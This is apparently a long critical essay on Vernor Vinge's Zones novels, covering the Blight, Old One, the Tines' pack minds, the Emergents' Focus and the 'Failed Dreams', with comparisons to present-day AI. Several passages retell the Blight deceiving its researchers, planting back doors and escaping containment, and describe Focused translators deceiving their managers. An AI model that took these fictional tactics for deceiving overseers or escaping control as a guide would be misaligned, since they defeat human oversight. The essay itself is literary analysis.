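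*LLMs through the eyes of Vinge*, an online essay that compares the novel's minds with present-day language models, sums up the episode as a loss of control. According to the essay, the researchers believed that they could keep the Blight isolated, learn from it, and shut it off if it proved dangerous. The prologue shows them holding the first two beliefs but mentions no plan for shutting anything off. The isolation keeps outsiders from noticing what is happening and does nothing to contain the Blight. No supply ship has visited for six months, a precaution that the archive itself suggested early on as part of a trap.

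By the time anyone is suspicious, the Blight controls every camera in the lab and every message from home. Sjana and Arne Olsndot, the parents of Jefri and Johanna, go down an airless tunnel and press their helmets together to talk unheard. Even there, the dust at their feet is probably relaying what they say to the Blight.

The reader learns this from two other minds, copies of Sjana and Arne that were among the "ego-level programs" the researchers had started some weeks earlier. The copies are hiding in the network from the growing Blight, which they think is three days old. One of them reasons that the Blight should have found them long ago, and their survival suggests that the archive also held something else, perhaps an antidote. They agree on a plan to deceive the Blight, but it can work only if they get word to the outside.

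In the last hour, the narrator describes the Blight almost entirely in terms of time. Each hour is longer for it than all the time before, and soon each second is. If a mind experiences as much in an hour as in its whole past, its total experience doubles every hour and grows nearly 17 million-fold in a day. Doubling every second would multiply it by a billion billion within a minute, so the descriptions are hardly literal, but they suggest the acceleration Vinge had in mind.

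Meanwhile the humans have put their children into coldsleep aboard a freighter and refitted an armed frigate. The Blight knows about the escape and tolerates it because people are still somewhat useful. Then a routine check of the lab's oldest database finds a record of a quantum data container, loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. The Blight abandons its schedule, kills everyone left on the ground and rebuilds itself. In ten seconds it changes more than a human civilization would in ten thousand years.

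The Blight has no weapon except a communications laser, too weak to melt steel at that distance. The frigate's crew have switched off most of their sensors, hoping to be safe if they receive nothing. But the ship cannot jump without a sensor that reports faults in one of its drive spines. The laser flickers on that sensor, the ship's software stops to read the signal, and the signal opens a back door that the Blight planted before the launch. Its agents take over the ship milliseconds before the jump, but the drive is already discharging and they cannot stop it. Without automatic control, the jump destroys the ship.

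The Blight concludes that whatever was in the container has burned, and it hardly notices the freighter jumping away with Countermeasure aboard. The copies presumably made the database entry as a decoy. Vinge wanted the Blight ignorant at this point so that it would be less prepared to search the Low Beyond, but in a later note he decided that it must have discovered the trick offstage.

Clute says the expedition is "more or less wiped out instantly". The killing takes only seconds, but it follows more than a year of helpful cooperation. The people who carry the antidote out do not outthink a Power. The Blight is sure that mere humans could not have deceived it, and when it searches its own design, it finds blind spots that something else had put there.

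### How the Blight spreads

The Blight then takes over whole civilizations in the same way, by getting inside things that people trust. Its attack on Relay begins with a few grams of self-copying material that drifts in over several weeks and then destroys the advanced automation Relay depends on. Relay's docks are a platform a thousand kilometres across, held up by antigravity rather than orbiting. When the antigravity fails, the docks fall, just as a fleet of nearly four thousand ships arrives.

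The Blight's longest deception involves the Skroderiders, intelligent plants that ride mechanical carts. The Blight helped design the carts, and apparently the plants, during its earlier life billions of years ago. It can turn a Rider into an agent, and does this to Greenstalk, one of the two Riders on the *Out of Band II*, during the stop at Harmonious Repose. Its fleet later sends the ship some thirty messages in the format that the carts use for maintenance. Pham has the ship reject them all unread, then worries that it may not have obeyed, because Riders designed it.

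Vinge ranked the Blight low among the Powers, though to a human reader this looks like the work of something supreme. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, a 2011 interview given just after he published *The Children of the Sky*, he called the Blight "not a high performance superbeing" but "a bottom feeder", one of the few Powers that try to make a living at the border between the Transcend and everything below. He added that the Transcend has far more variety than people expect from talk of empires, including beings something like superintelligent plants. He thought the people of the High Lab had been taken advantage of, since the active evil was there before they arrived.

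Old One, a character in the novel, shares this low opinion. While the Blight is killing it, Old One calls its attacker "a wimpy cur that fouls its own den" and says the Blight could not kill another Power in a billion years. Vinge's remark need not conflict with that scene, because Old One also realizes that its enemy is very old and very big. Such a mind might be a poor specimen by the standards of the Transcend and still overwhelm a better one.

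### Applied theology

People in the Beyond study the Powers in a field called applied theology. As Ravna knows, truly superhuman minds are possible only in the Transcend, so applied theologians have to study the Powers from another region of the galaxy.

The character who compares the lower Zones to the deep ocean, and people to creatures of the abyss, adds that the beings at the surface do fish, and that they sometimes "blight the upper levels with poisons we don't even understand". Vinge's comparisons with a dog and a goldfish, discussed earlier, concern whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one. The ocean comparison also concerns how far a greater mind can reach, which explains how ordinary people can live in the same galaxy as gods. A Power cannot come down and still be a Power, so it has to send ships, messages or agents, and the theologians below see only those.

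The field still classifies the Powers. Grondr, Ravna's employer at Relay, describes Old One as a variant of the "Type 73 pattern", which is rarely malicious. Grondr also knows which civilization Old One came from. The experts call the Blight a "Class Two perversion", where a perversion is a malign Power. Vinge considered working out a consistent system of classes but seems to have dropped the idea, so the numbers don't follow one.

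The theologians' predictions are unreliable. Some weeks after the Blight appears, its expansion slows. The conventional view is that a perversion reaches natural limits, and Old One agrees. Grondr's staff start planning for when the Blight tires of its game, and one of the Skroderiders cheerfully says that the Blight is settling into middle age. Relay falls the same evening as the Skroderider's remark.

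Powers also rarely communicate for more than five or ten years, so Grondr's marketing department jokingly calls an eleven-year-old Power "Old One". Perhaps the Powers that fall silent lose interest, turn into something else or die. There are a million explanations, thousands of them supposedly from Powers themselves.

Ravna prefers a simple explanation for why Powers don't last. Animals change only at the pace of evolution, while a civilization of human-level minds reaches the limits of its Zone in a few thousand years. In the Transcend, superhuman minds can arise so fast that they destroy their makers, and she isn't surprised that such minds don't last. Vinge made a similar argument from evolution in his 1993 essay. Speed alone would explain much of their short lifespan. If a Power thought a million times faster than humans, the ratio Vinge used for his imaginary prisoner, ten years of contact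 would be ten million years for the Power.

### Old One and its agent

Old One first appears as a difficult customer. It uses almost five per cent of Relay's capacity, makes nine out of ten remote requests to the archive, and refuses to let Grondr send the less urgent data by ship. It can outbid anyone in the Middle Beyond, but Grondr would still like to be rid of it, because it is crowding out customers who will be there long after it has gone, and nothing it could offer in payment would keep its value that long.

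It is also negotiating for Pham. He has already gone from medieval prince to star trader and from the Slow Zone to the Beyond, and he sees the Transcend as the next step up. Ravna admires him but thinks he has not had time to learn that "the rules change when the players are more than human". She imagines him ending up as countless copies in a simulation of human nature.

Old One wants a body at Relay. It speaks and acts through Pham, using Relay's transceivers and receiving equipment hidden in his flesh. On the night of the attack, he walks up to Ravna on a beach and talks for a while before she realizes that someone else is speaking. She is sure only when her wrist display shows that a single customer has seized three transceivers. Old One is fighting for its life thousands of light years away and has little attention to spare. Pham drools and his eyes wander as Old One apologizes for not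 being charming and explains that it is relying on his instincts.

Ravna had earlier asked Old One to help against the Blight, and it had refused. Vinge retold what is presumably the same conversation to Gizmodo. In that version, the Power says it could help, but compares itself to a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants. The neighbour has rudely dismissed its complaint and it isn't willing to get into a gunfight, so the humans will have to put up with him. People seem to be the plants in this comparison. In the novel, Old One says as it dies that it never took the Blight seriously, which is a less prudent reason.

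The Power's last act is to fill Pham's head with whatever it can send, which it calls "making room". The novel calls what remains in him "godshatter", and Clute calls Pham a "partial" of the Power. From then on, Pham can use knowledge he cannot explain.

The godshatter works mostly when Pham is not aware of it. He stares at the ship's displays for hours, or goes through the library faster than anyone could consciously read, and afterwards remembers almost nothing. He labels the map of the pursuing fleets and admits to Ravna that he doesn't know what some of the labels mean. He tells her that the godshatter is very narrow, is not alive, and may in some ways not even be very smart. Only "good old Pham Nuwen" is there to fly the ship.

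The best example is Pham's advice to the human fleet about which enemy ships to destroy. It seems like nonsense at the time, and people die following it. When the Slow Zone sweeps outward, the Blight's surviving ships are thirty light years from Tines' World, and none has a ramjet. Pham reckons that they will need a thousand years to arrive. A ramjet as fast as those of his old trading fleet, which reached almost a third of the speed of light, could have made the trip in about a century.

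The plan then makes complete sense to Ravna and to the reader. It also led Vinge to note, in July 1991, that if the godshatter thought those ships worth destroying, there was probably something on Tines' World that could still help the Blight after the surge. He was inferring a Power's reasons from its actions, much as his fictional theologians do.

Old One also left Pham afraid that his memories were false and that he had never been a real person. As Pham dies, the last trace of Old One lets him see that the memories are real. Old One had assembled his body from several corpses, but there was only one mind among them, and it was too strong for Old One to control without first making it doubt itself. The trace leaves him gently, "as a human might pet a loyal dog", and tells him he is more of a brave wolf.

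### Speed, scale or kind

None of this proves that a Power is strongly superhuman, meaning better in kind than a person and not just faster. A human mind with enough time, or a great many human minds working together, could do some of what Powers do. The table sorts the main cases.

| What happens | What speed or scale would explain | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| The Blight rebuilds itself in ten seconds | All of it, at thirty billion times the human pace | Nothing |
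| The Blight enters the frigate through one sensor | Nearly all, since a skilled intruder with years to study the ship might find the same way in | Very little |
| Powers stop communicating after a few years | Much of it, since a few years are an age to a fast mind | What they turn into |
| Old One searches an archive, bargains with Relay and operates Pham | The amount of work | How it remains one mind |
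| Two copied minds spread, thin out and shrink across a network | None of it | Another way of being a self |
| The godshatter gives Pham plans that he cannot explain | The time it takes him | Why he cannot follow them |
| Powers struggle in ways with "more angles than anything down here" | Impossible to say | The angles, which the reader never sees |

The copies of Sjana and Arne are better evidence of how the novel portrays such minds than any Power is. They stay separate because the link between them is barely wider than the one between two people talking. They spread over a dozen workstations, shrink in some places until they almost remember being human, and fade to the faintest awareness when they need to hide. In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that strongly superhuman beings would have very fast communication and changeable selves like these. Running the human Sjana and Arne a million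 times faster would not give them any of these abilities. Yet the copies' conversation is easy to follow. One is hopeful and the other gloomy, and both are sorry for the humans.

The godshatter is a harder case, because a few hours of Pham's trance might produce "an instant of Power-grade thought" in a human brain. But the brain is running Old One's programs, and nothing in the book suggests that Pham could have reached the same result by thinking in his own way for longer. The godshatter therefore doesn't show that a Power is only a faster person. Pham is closer to Vinge's other dog, the one whose mind someone cleverly rewires before speeding it up. The difference in kind lies in the program, and the lack of speed only limits how much of it Pham can run.

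### What happens to a mind that changes Zone

A mind that moves inward through the Zones becomes less capable, not just slower. Pham remembers travelling to the edge of the Unthinking Depths with an expedition of twenty ships, 250 light years toward the core. The ships dropped out of contact one after another, some after computer failures and some after "gross incompetence". The last crew found a barely habitable planet while "staggering around at about IQ 60". Pham remembers fooling with the life support, and thinks this is probably what killed them.

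Pham's crew fool with a working life-support system, and they seem to have lost the ability to see that they should leave it alone. Slow thinking alone wouldn't explain this mistake. It can make someone look stupid in an emergency, because the right answer comes too late, but a mind that was slow and otherwise sound would have left the system alone.

Moving outward to a higher Zone does not make people smarter. Better minds can exist there, but someone has to build them. The researchers at the High Lab live in the Transcend for more than a year without becoming cleverer, and Ravna's thinking does not improve when Countermeasure briefly pulls the border inward past Tines' World. Vinge had considered making it improve. In his notes of April 1991, the humans are "affected somehow" and the packs of Tines are affected a good deal, and a draft included strange "superpacks" that formed while the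 sun was dim. Vinge removed the superpacks after a reader of the manuscript pointed out that such minds would probably need high-bandwidth links even in the Transcend.

Pham is the exception, because the godshatter and Countermeasure are already in him when the border moves. For a few minutes he can perceive things beyond the Powers. As the Slow Zone returns, he loses ways of perceiving as well as speed. His senses shrink to "what eyes can see and ears can hear", and Old One's ghost retreats "as thought's potential ebbed".

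The Blight also does badly this far down. Pham calls its fleet pitiful. Vinge saw that readers might find the fleet incompetent and planned to explain that its machines had not been made in the Transcend. Much earlier, the agents that seize the frigate are "not even human equivalent", though the cause there is the ship's primitive computers rather than the Zone.

One of Vinge's notes supports the idea that the Zones only slow thought down. In it he supposes that a machine with a human-level mind could exist in the Slow Zone. A civilization there could in theory build one from scratch, but the computing would usually take longer than the civilization lasted. He added in June 1991 that he was not sure how serious this was. Vinge kept the stricter rule in the published novel. What happens to Pham at the edge of the Depths and at his death is much better evidence that minds lose some kinds of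 thought altogether.

### Motives that a human can follow

A sceptical reader can grant all this and still object that the Powers want ordinary things. The Blight is hungry, suspicious and afraid of dying. It lies, plants back doors and poisons its enemies, as a human spy might. Old One is proud, underestimates a rival, regrets it and wants revenge. It controls Pham by undermining his confidence, as people often do to one another. A quarrel between neighbours could explain its refusal to help. If every act of a Power that the reader sees has a motive like these, the narrator asserts that Powers differ in kind from humans but never shows it.

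Vinge's defenders can answer that the Powers the reader meets are unusual. Most Powers stop communicating with the Beyond after a few years, and one that takes over civilizations or buys data from a librarian's employer is probably among the easiest to understand. His remark about the bottom feeder fits this answer, and so do the superintelligent plants. He also told Blaschke in 2003 that an alien civilization past its own Singularity would be significantly harder to understand than one that had not reached it.

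The novel itself contains part of this answer. The narrator offers the Blight's emotions only as an approximation. When Old One explains why it will help Ravna after all, it starts to say that helping her will be a measure of something, then stops and says that "vengeance is a motive you would understand". Vinge also suggested in an undated note that Powers only seem capricious "because of our small interface with them". On this view, the human motives we see in a Power are what remains of its reasons after they pass through that interface.

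The text supports the objection better, at least on motives. The answer gives a good reason why the reader should not expect to see an incomprehensible Power, but the same reason would work equally well for a novel whose Powers were just fast, greedy people. The answer is also weaker for the scenes in which the narrator goes inside the Blight's mind, because the reader is no longer seeing the Power through a narrow channel.

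A mind above the human limit can still have a motive that people understand. A dog may understand that its owner is hungry and have no idea what a supermarket is. A better test is whether a Power ever does something for reasons people never work out. The advice about the ramjets seems to meet this test until Ravna sees what it was for. The Blight's pause before the attack on Relay comes closer, because nobody in the book ever learns the reason. But in June 1991 Vinge wrote that it was not clear to him either why the Blight had slowed up, unless it was planning the attack on Old One.

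## Living under the limit: packs, Focus and the Failed Dreams

Most people in Vinge's galaxy never deal with a Power. They live where minds can't get beyond about the human level, and much of the series is about how they cope. The doglike Tines form packs that combine several poor minds into one good one. In *A Deepness in the Sky*, human traders keep every useful program ever written, while their enemies turn people into tools. The young refugees of *The Children of the Sky* grew up with machines that did much of their thinking for them, and now have to manage without them.

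### Packs on Tines' World

A single Tine is not much smarter than a dog. In a piece for his publisher's newsletter, Vinge explained that a pack of four to eight is about as smart as one human. Packs of more than seven are often "dopey", though, and a group of more than ten is a mindless mob. Group minds had been in science fiction since Stapledon's novels of the 1930s, but they usually had thousands or millions of members. Vinge could think of very few with fewer than ten.

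The members of a pack think together by ultrasound. Vinge planned to give them a natural radio sense until an early reader of the manuscript suggested sound. Sound travels about a million times more slowly than light, and a few metres of air absorb most of it at very high frequencies. The members of a pack therefore have to stay close together, while different packs have to keep some distance apart because each can hear the other's thoughts as noise.

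Early in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a pack starts to lose its intelligence because it has become too small, even though the Zone hasn't changed. A Tine called Peregrine is crossing a battlefield when a fragment of another pack kills one of his four members. According to SuperSummary, his mind breaks down and the three survivors start turning back into ordinary animals. Then a scarred stray from the enemy side begs to join them, and the four become a person again, Peregrine Wickwrackscar, who is partly somebody new.

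*Children of the Sky (Excerpt)* (2011), the opening of the third novel, shows a pack that is too large. The exiled spymaster Vendacious and his servant try to enter a factory, where the gatekeeper is a pack of nine or ten, with more members out of sight indoors. It offers them job applications after they say they don't want jobs. When asked whether its orders might not apply to them, it thinks for almost five seconds and decides that they do. Vendacious wishes he could talk to "someone with a mind". The official who eventually comes out, a pack of five, is quick and rather dangerous.

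| Members | Usual ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About a dog's | The scarred stray |
| 3 | Not enough for a person, at least in Peregrine's case | Peregrine after his loss |
| 4 to 7 | About human | Peregrine Wickwrackscar, with four |
| 8 to 10 | Sometimes human, often dull | The factory's owner, with eight; its gatekeeper, with nine or more |
| More than 10 | A mob | Crowds of Tines |

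The ultrasound probably explains why large packs do badly. Five animals make ten pairs, but ten animals make forty-five. They all share the same few metres of air, and those at the edges may not hear one another. If ultrasound is the cause, the limit on a Tine's mind comes from its body rather than its Zone. The abandoned "superpacks" of the early draft had the same problem. Vinge told Publishers Weekly in 2011 that things should get more complicated once the Tines use electronics to carry their mindsounds farther.

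A pack's mind also depends on which animals are in it. The factory's owner, Tycoon, consists of four middle-aged adults and four puppies. He remembers with some distress that he was "once an inventor", before he split in two and the half with "so many ideas" moved away. He now has plenty of members and is very rich, but he mostly does accounting. Letson (2011), in *Russell Letson reviews Vernor Vinge*, mentions other cases from the same novel. Queen Woodcarver's personality is unsteady while she takes in a new puppy, and a pack called Screwfloss spends most of the story as a "remnant" after losing a key member. Someone has also designed a genius pack.

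The Tines can therefore deliberately put together a mind with the talents they want, something humans mostly leave to luck. But the resulting selves are unstable. A pack can outlive all its original members, and Vinge called its mortality "a matter of contingency and definition". SF Encyclopedia describes the Tines as "more gestalt than Hive Mind", which seems right, since each pack is an individual with its own character and no pack speaks for the species.

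The Tines' one possible way past their limit is the Choir, a vast crowd of them in the tropics. By the usual rule it should be a mindless mob, but Tycoon finds ways to use its abilities, and Letson wonders what sort of creature might be emerging from it.

Vendacious assures Tycoon that the smartest humans are hardly cleverer than "a mismatched foursome". He says they can't do a street haggler's sums and barely remember the sounds they hear. He is a convicted traitor trying to start a war, so his assessment is not neutral. Tycoon does not dispute the sums, but he objects that humans are superb inventors. Two species can be roughly equally intelligent overall and still find each other stupid.

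### The Failed Dreams

*A Deepness in the Sky*, the prequel, takes place entirely in the Slow Zone. Two human fleets, one from the Qeng Ho, a trading culture, and one from the authoritarian Emergents, travel to a star that shines for only 35 years in every 250. Its one planet is home to the Spiders, aliens who sleep underground through the dark and have recently rediscovered radio. The Emergents infect the traders with a slow-acting virus at a banquet and attack when the symptoms appear. They win, but both fleets are so badly damaged that everyone has to wait decades for the Spiders to develop the industry to repair the ships.

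Nobody in the book knows that the Zones exist, but people do know that certain inventions never arrive, and they call these the Failed Dreams. Walton (2011), in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, lists true artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and faster-than-light travel. In her earlier Reactor essay she adds really good life extension, and says that the dreams "have kept receding as they are chased". People in the novel live for about 500 years, so they must have hoped for much more. *A Finite Future* mentions that they will also never have automatic translation between languages or the ability to copy minds into computers.

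Physics rules these things out, but the characters can't tell a law of nature from a long run of bad engineering. The software researcher Alex Groce reads the book in terms of engineering. He thinks its plot depends on "No Silver Bullet", an essay in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single invention would make programming dramatically more productive. Groce thinks AI is the only silver bullet Vinge would have found plausible, and AI is impossible in the Slow Zone.

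Instead, the Qeng Ho traders have kept programs from thousands of years of history, so almost anything a crew needs already exists somewhere in the ship's library. A "programmer-archaeologist" finds it and makes it work. The Qeng Ho's oldest clock program counts from what is evidently the zero second of Unix, an operating system from around 1970. The traders think they count time from the first human step on the Moon, about fifteen million seconds earlier.

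When the young Pham Nuwen learns how this software fits together, he proposes rewriting all of it. His teachers answer that he and a thousand people as good as him would need a century, and would end up with a different mess. The layers of software were written for quite different situations, and their inconsistencies sometimes kill people. But in an emergency, the crew use code written 500 years earlier for a similar problem with frozen passengers, with only minor changes.

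The limit also affects everyday work. In the opening chapters, which the publisher reprinted as *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky* (2023), a culture that can cross fifty light years still has junior starship crew, including a nineteen-year-old, clean bacterial sewage filters by hand. Machines could do most of the job, but it involves "judgment calls that eluded the best automation".

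Civilizations rise and fall in the same setting. The Qeng Ho have collected the best work of a hundred of them, and they broadcast technical information to everybody, partly so that fallen worlds will recover sooner and be better customers. The Emergents are recovering from a collapse with the help of those broadcasts. Walton describes two civilizations that Pham visits at their peak, when their technology cannot advance any further and they are using every resource they have, so they have no flexibility left.

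This is a good explanation of why a fixed limit might lead to collapse. A society that keeps inventing things can sometimes invent its way out of a shortage, but one that has already found everything it can ever find has to rely on efficiency, and a very efficient system has few reserves when something goes wrong. Collapse isn't inevitable on this account, since a society could decide to keep some reserves. Pham wants to prevent it with an interstellar empire that would hold civilization together, and he spends much of his very long life looking for a way to run one.

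Most other people in the novel don't mind the limit much. *A Finite Future* observes that they want to make a living, fall in love and have children, and they accept the technology they were born with. The Spiders are the exception. They are in the middle of their first great burst of invention and don't yet know that it will end.

### Focus

At the banquet, shortly after the Emergents' leader toasts "a greater focus in the future", a linguist named Trixia Bonsol concludes from the way the Emergents talk that they are used to owning people. Her boyfriend, the apprentice trader Ezr Vinh, doubts it. "Technical people don't make good slaves," he tells her, because everything falls apart without their wholehearted cooperation. His argument is reasonable and has some historical support, but the Emergents have found a way around the problem with Focus.

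Focus began as a plague called mindrot on the Emergents' home world. The Emergents learned to manage the virus and now use a variant that lives in the victim's brain. Technicians use a machine something like an MRI scanner to make the virus release toxins at chosen spots. The victim stops caring about everything except one speciality and works on it without being told to. This gives the Emergents the wholehearted cooperation that Ezr thought a slave-owner could never get. They usually educate someone first and apply Focus once the person is an expert.

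Before the attack, Qeng Ho analysts judge the Emergents' automation strange and perhaps better than their own. The Emergents do get better results, but by making people part of their systems. These Focused workers can translate, fly ships, design a park or run the software that controls everything else. The review *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* (2024) stresses that Focus is explicitly not AI; the novel treats AI as too rigid and uncreative for such work.

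Focus gives the Emergents more attention from each expert, but it does not raise the limit on intelligence. The brain runs no faster, so a Focused person isn't even weakly superhuman in the terms of Vinge's 1993 essay. Suppose an expert manages four really good hours a day and Focus makes it sixteen. One person then does the work of four, and can do some things that four separate people could not, because nobody has to explain the problem to anyone else. Focus can't repeat this gain, because a day has only 24 hours.

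Focus takes away nearly everything in a person's life except the work. The Emergents call the Focused "zipheads", and Walton calls them "unquestionably slaves". The Emergents cannot always reverse the process. After the battle they Focus many of the Qeng Ho, including Trixia, who had been the first to suspect them and who becomes a translator of the Spiders' language. Ezr goes on visiting her for years. Once he tells her, "You are not a machine. You're a human being." She goes on typing for ten or fifteen seconds, then looks up in surprise and asks, "Really? I'm not a machine?"

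One of Walton's readers worked out that somebody on the planet had heard Ezr through Trixia and was answering him through her. The habitat is about five light-seconds from the planet, so a message takes about ten seconds round trip. Some of the Spiders have long been in secret contact with the translators, and *A Finite Future* explains that they naturally assume the Focused are AIs in revolt.

The translators have also been deceiving everyone else. They describe the Spiders in cosy human terms, with friendly names and bright, airy rooms, but the humans who finally land on the planet find dark lairs with ladders. Walton says the translators did this on purpose, for their own reasons. Focus evidently leaves more of a person intact than the Emergents believe, and the translators' secret link with the Spiders helps to bring down the Emergent rulers.

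Walton recalls that in online discussions after the book came out, many people said they would use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible. She thinks it would soon stop being voluntary, because employers would hire only people who had "volunteered". This seems right to me for any workplace where people compete for jobs, and a guarantee that Focus was reversible wouldn't prevent it.

Pham is tempted too, because his empire might work if Focused people ran it. Groce connects this temptation with the Failed Dreams, calling the impossibility of AI "a sorrow and a threat to human potential" because it leads Pham to consider monstrous ways of making up for it. Ezr opposes him, and Pham finally accepts that the empire would not justify the harm. At the end of the book, he plans to free every Focused person in Emergent space and then look for the source of the strange star near the galactic core,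 which readers of the earlier novel know is the wrong direction.

### Children without their tools

The refugees in *The Children of the Sky* grew up with machines of nearly superhuman ability and then lost them, whereas nobody in *A Deepness in the Sky* has ever had true AI. Most of the story takes place on Tines' World, ten years after Countermeasure pushed the Slow Zone outward over the planet. The *Out of Band II*, now called *Oobii*, is a grounded ship with a good library and very limited computers. Vinge told Gizmodo that the young people come from "the edge of a Singularity and beyond" and would probably prefer to be called the children of heaven.

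They are clever, but much of their cleverness depended on what they call thinking tools. Letson describes their trouble with objects so dumb that a person has to operate them and that might even break. They think step-by-step programming is for small children and idiots. When one of them needs a cure for a disease, they are surprised at how hard medical experiments are to run, because they expect the machines to do that part.

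Vinge pointed out to Publishers Weekly that the Children come from a more advanced civilization than Ravna does, which reverses the usual relation between a teacher and her pupils. She plans to raise the Tines from medieval technology to spaceflight before the rest of the Blight's fleet arrives. She has an excellent guide in the work of hobbyists who have spent thousands of years studying how civilizations recover from collapse, which is common in the Slow Zone. Using programs that work through trees of possible decisions, they have found that a civilization can skip large parts of the usual history of technology.

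Ravna skips many steps by giving the Tines telephones of roughly 1980s design, with her ship's computer managing the traffic among them. Vinge admitted to Gizmodo that this creates "a single point of failure". The whole network depends on a machine that nobody on the planet could replace. Vendacious similarly tells Tycoon that humans own devices they do not understand and cannot rebuild, and that the devices will wear out. He says this to make humans look like thieves, but he is largely right about the devices.

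The Children's frustration becomes political. They were asleep when the Blight awoke, and have only Ravna's word for what happened. A group called the Deniers can't believe that their parents were foolish enough to wake a hostile Power. Some even decide that the Blight's fleet is coming to rescue them. They also want the long lives they were promised, and would rather spend the colony's resources on medicine than on defence. Vendacious encourages the worst of them through one of the older Children, a gifted politician without a conscience, and they remove Ravna from power.

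The people who would rather welcome the Blight than learn to program have some reason for their doubts. Ravna controls the ship, the library and the history, and no one else can check any of them. Besides comfort, the Children have lost a way of finding things out that did not depend on trusting one adult. Vinge later cited their attitude when he warned that losing the software that helps large groups of people think together would be a disaster.

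### Reading the novels through language models

The 2026 essay that compares Vinge's minds with language models makes its strongest claims about these two books. It calls Focus "a technology for turning humans into LLMs", or large language models, the AI behind present-day chatbots. One of the novel's characters calls the Focused "analytical engines". They analyse data, translate and write programs. According to the essay, they also share some of the models' faults: they sometimes make things up, they satisfy the letter of a task without doing what their managers wanted, and their training biases their work.

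This describes very well what it is like to use such a worker. The Emergents' managers give instructions in ordinary language to something fluent, tireless and knowledgeable, and often get superb work back. They cannot easily tell when the work is wrong or whether it serves some other purpose, as the translators' portrait of the Spiders shows.

The essay goes too far when it suggests the resemblance shows that language models do something similar to part of a human brain. Vinge made his Focused workers out of human brains because his setting ruled out AI. They resemble brains because he invented them that way, and a novelist's invention isn't evidence about how a real program computes.

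The comparison between Focused people and language models also fails because one is much harder to supply than the other. Every Focused translator took twenty or more years to raise and educate, so the Emergents can only have as many as they capture or raise. Anyone with enough hardware can run another copy of a language model, which adds to the total ability available, whereas Focus only redirects ability that people already have. Focused people are also narrow by design, while one language model can translate a letter and then debug a program.

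The most important difference between Focus and a language model is moral. The Emergents enslave people who had lives before Focus and might, with luck, have lives after it. Whether a language model has any experience at all is an open question, and nobody destroyed a linguist's life to make one. So someone can think Focus is evil without taking any view on using a chatbot, even if the chatbot does the same work as well as a Focused person.

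The comparison with *Oobii* holds up better. The essayist admits to no longer being able to do some things unaided, and sympathizes with the Children, who expect to describe what they want and have the machine write the program. The essayist estimates that the stranded ship can compute about as well as people on Earth could in 2022. But the Children's machines fail because physics has changed around them, and no effort on Tines' World will bring them back, whereas a programmer who lost access to AI today would still live in a world where someone could build it again.

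### The "Age of Failed Dreams" and AI in 2026

Vinge treated the Failed Dreams as a possible forecast, though never as the most likely one. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he gave computer professionals four scenarios, one of which he called "Legacy Software Forever". In this scenario, hardware improves exponentially for a while and then levels off, perhaps because engineers run out of ideas or because programmers cannot manage software above a certain complexity. Programmers must choose between archaeology and reinventing the wheel. He said that *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place thousands of years after hardware levels off.

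Vinge developed the idea in February 2007 for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking about the next ten thousand years. This put him in an awkward position, according to the foundation's summary, because he believed a Singularity would make long-term thinking impractical (Long Now Foundation, 2007). So he asked what might happen without one. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) warned readers who might find the text out of context that he still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

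In this scenario, people never work out how to "do the software". Larger and larger projects fail, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Vinge gave air traffic control as an example. Human controllers occasionally let two planes collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. After enough failures, customers stop wanting faster computers that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, ends though no physical barrier is in sight. Research that relied on better computers also stagnates. Entertainment is still excellent and the databases are enormous, but by 2040 old nerds in retirement homes are asking what happened to the Singularity.

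In the novel the limit is physical, but here people fail at one thing, and the failure spreads through markets and laboratories until progress stops. This makes the scenario more plausible than the Zones but also more fragile, because a failure of ingenuity, unlike a law of nature, lasts only until somebody succeeds.

Vinge sketched three futures in which humanity never surpasses its own intelligence. In the first, the great powers return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and civilization is destroyed in a single afternoon. In the second, a Golden Age, the population declines gently, everyone becomes well off, and people live for centuries and plan accordingly. The third, which he called the Wheel of Time, is a cycle of disaster and recovery, and he cited *A Deepness in the Sky* as an example. He feared that the Wheel was much more plausible than the Golden Age. He said no one knew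 how deep or long the collapses would be, except that the worst might kill everyone.

His remedy also resembles the novel. He wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, eventually around other stars, linked by radio. Thousands of human societies, each with its own history, could then tell one another what had nearly destroyed them. The Qeng Ho broadcasts serve much the same purpose, though the Qeng Ho also expect to profit from them.

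By 2010 Vinge was more hopeful about software. He told a conference of AI researchers that they would probably achieve everything AI optimists had ever hoped for, and that if they didn't, the remaining problems would be "revelations in themselves" (Vinge, 2010).

The Age of Failed Dreams has not happened. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, recommends the announcement for its "clearly and beautifully human" prose, but Alpöge found the proof with the help of AI. The mathematician Terence Tao has also credited an AI-generated paper on one of Paul Erdős's problems with revealing a closer link between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit. The Emergents use people because they consider machines too rigid and uncreative, which is no longer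 true of real machines.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, goes much further. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, describes AI as working at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own, and considers it evident that the world is in the early stages of the Singularity. He acknowledges that he helps to build these systems. In his 2007 talk, Vinge defined the Singularity by creatures who surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Proofs in mathematics cannot settle whether that is happening, but they rule out a world in which nobody ever learned to write the software. Vinge's wars and collapses remain possible, since none of them requires AI to fail.

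They also don't show that any machine is conscious. The Slow Zone's rule forbids sentient machines, and Vinge generally treats a machine's ability and its sentience as arriving together, but real software can be capable without settling whether it is sentient. The 2024 reviewer notes that real-time translation, which the Slow Zone should make impossible, already exists. It works whether or not the program understands a word. The Spiders made the opposite mistake with Trixia when they judged her by her work and took a person for a machine.

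## What early singularitarians took from the novel

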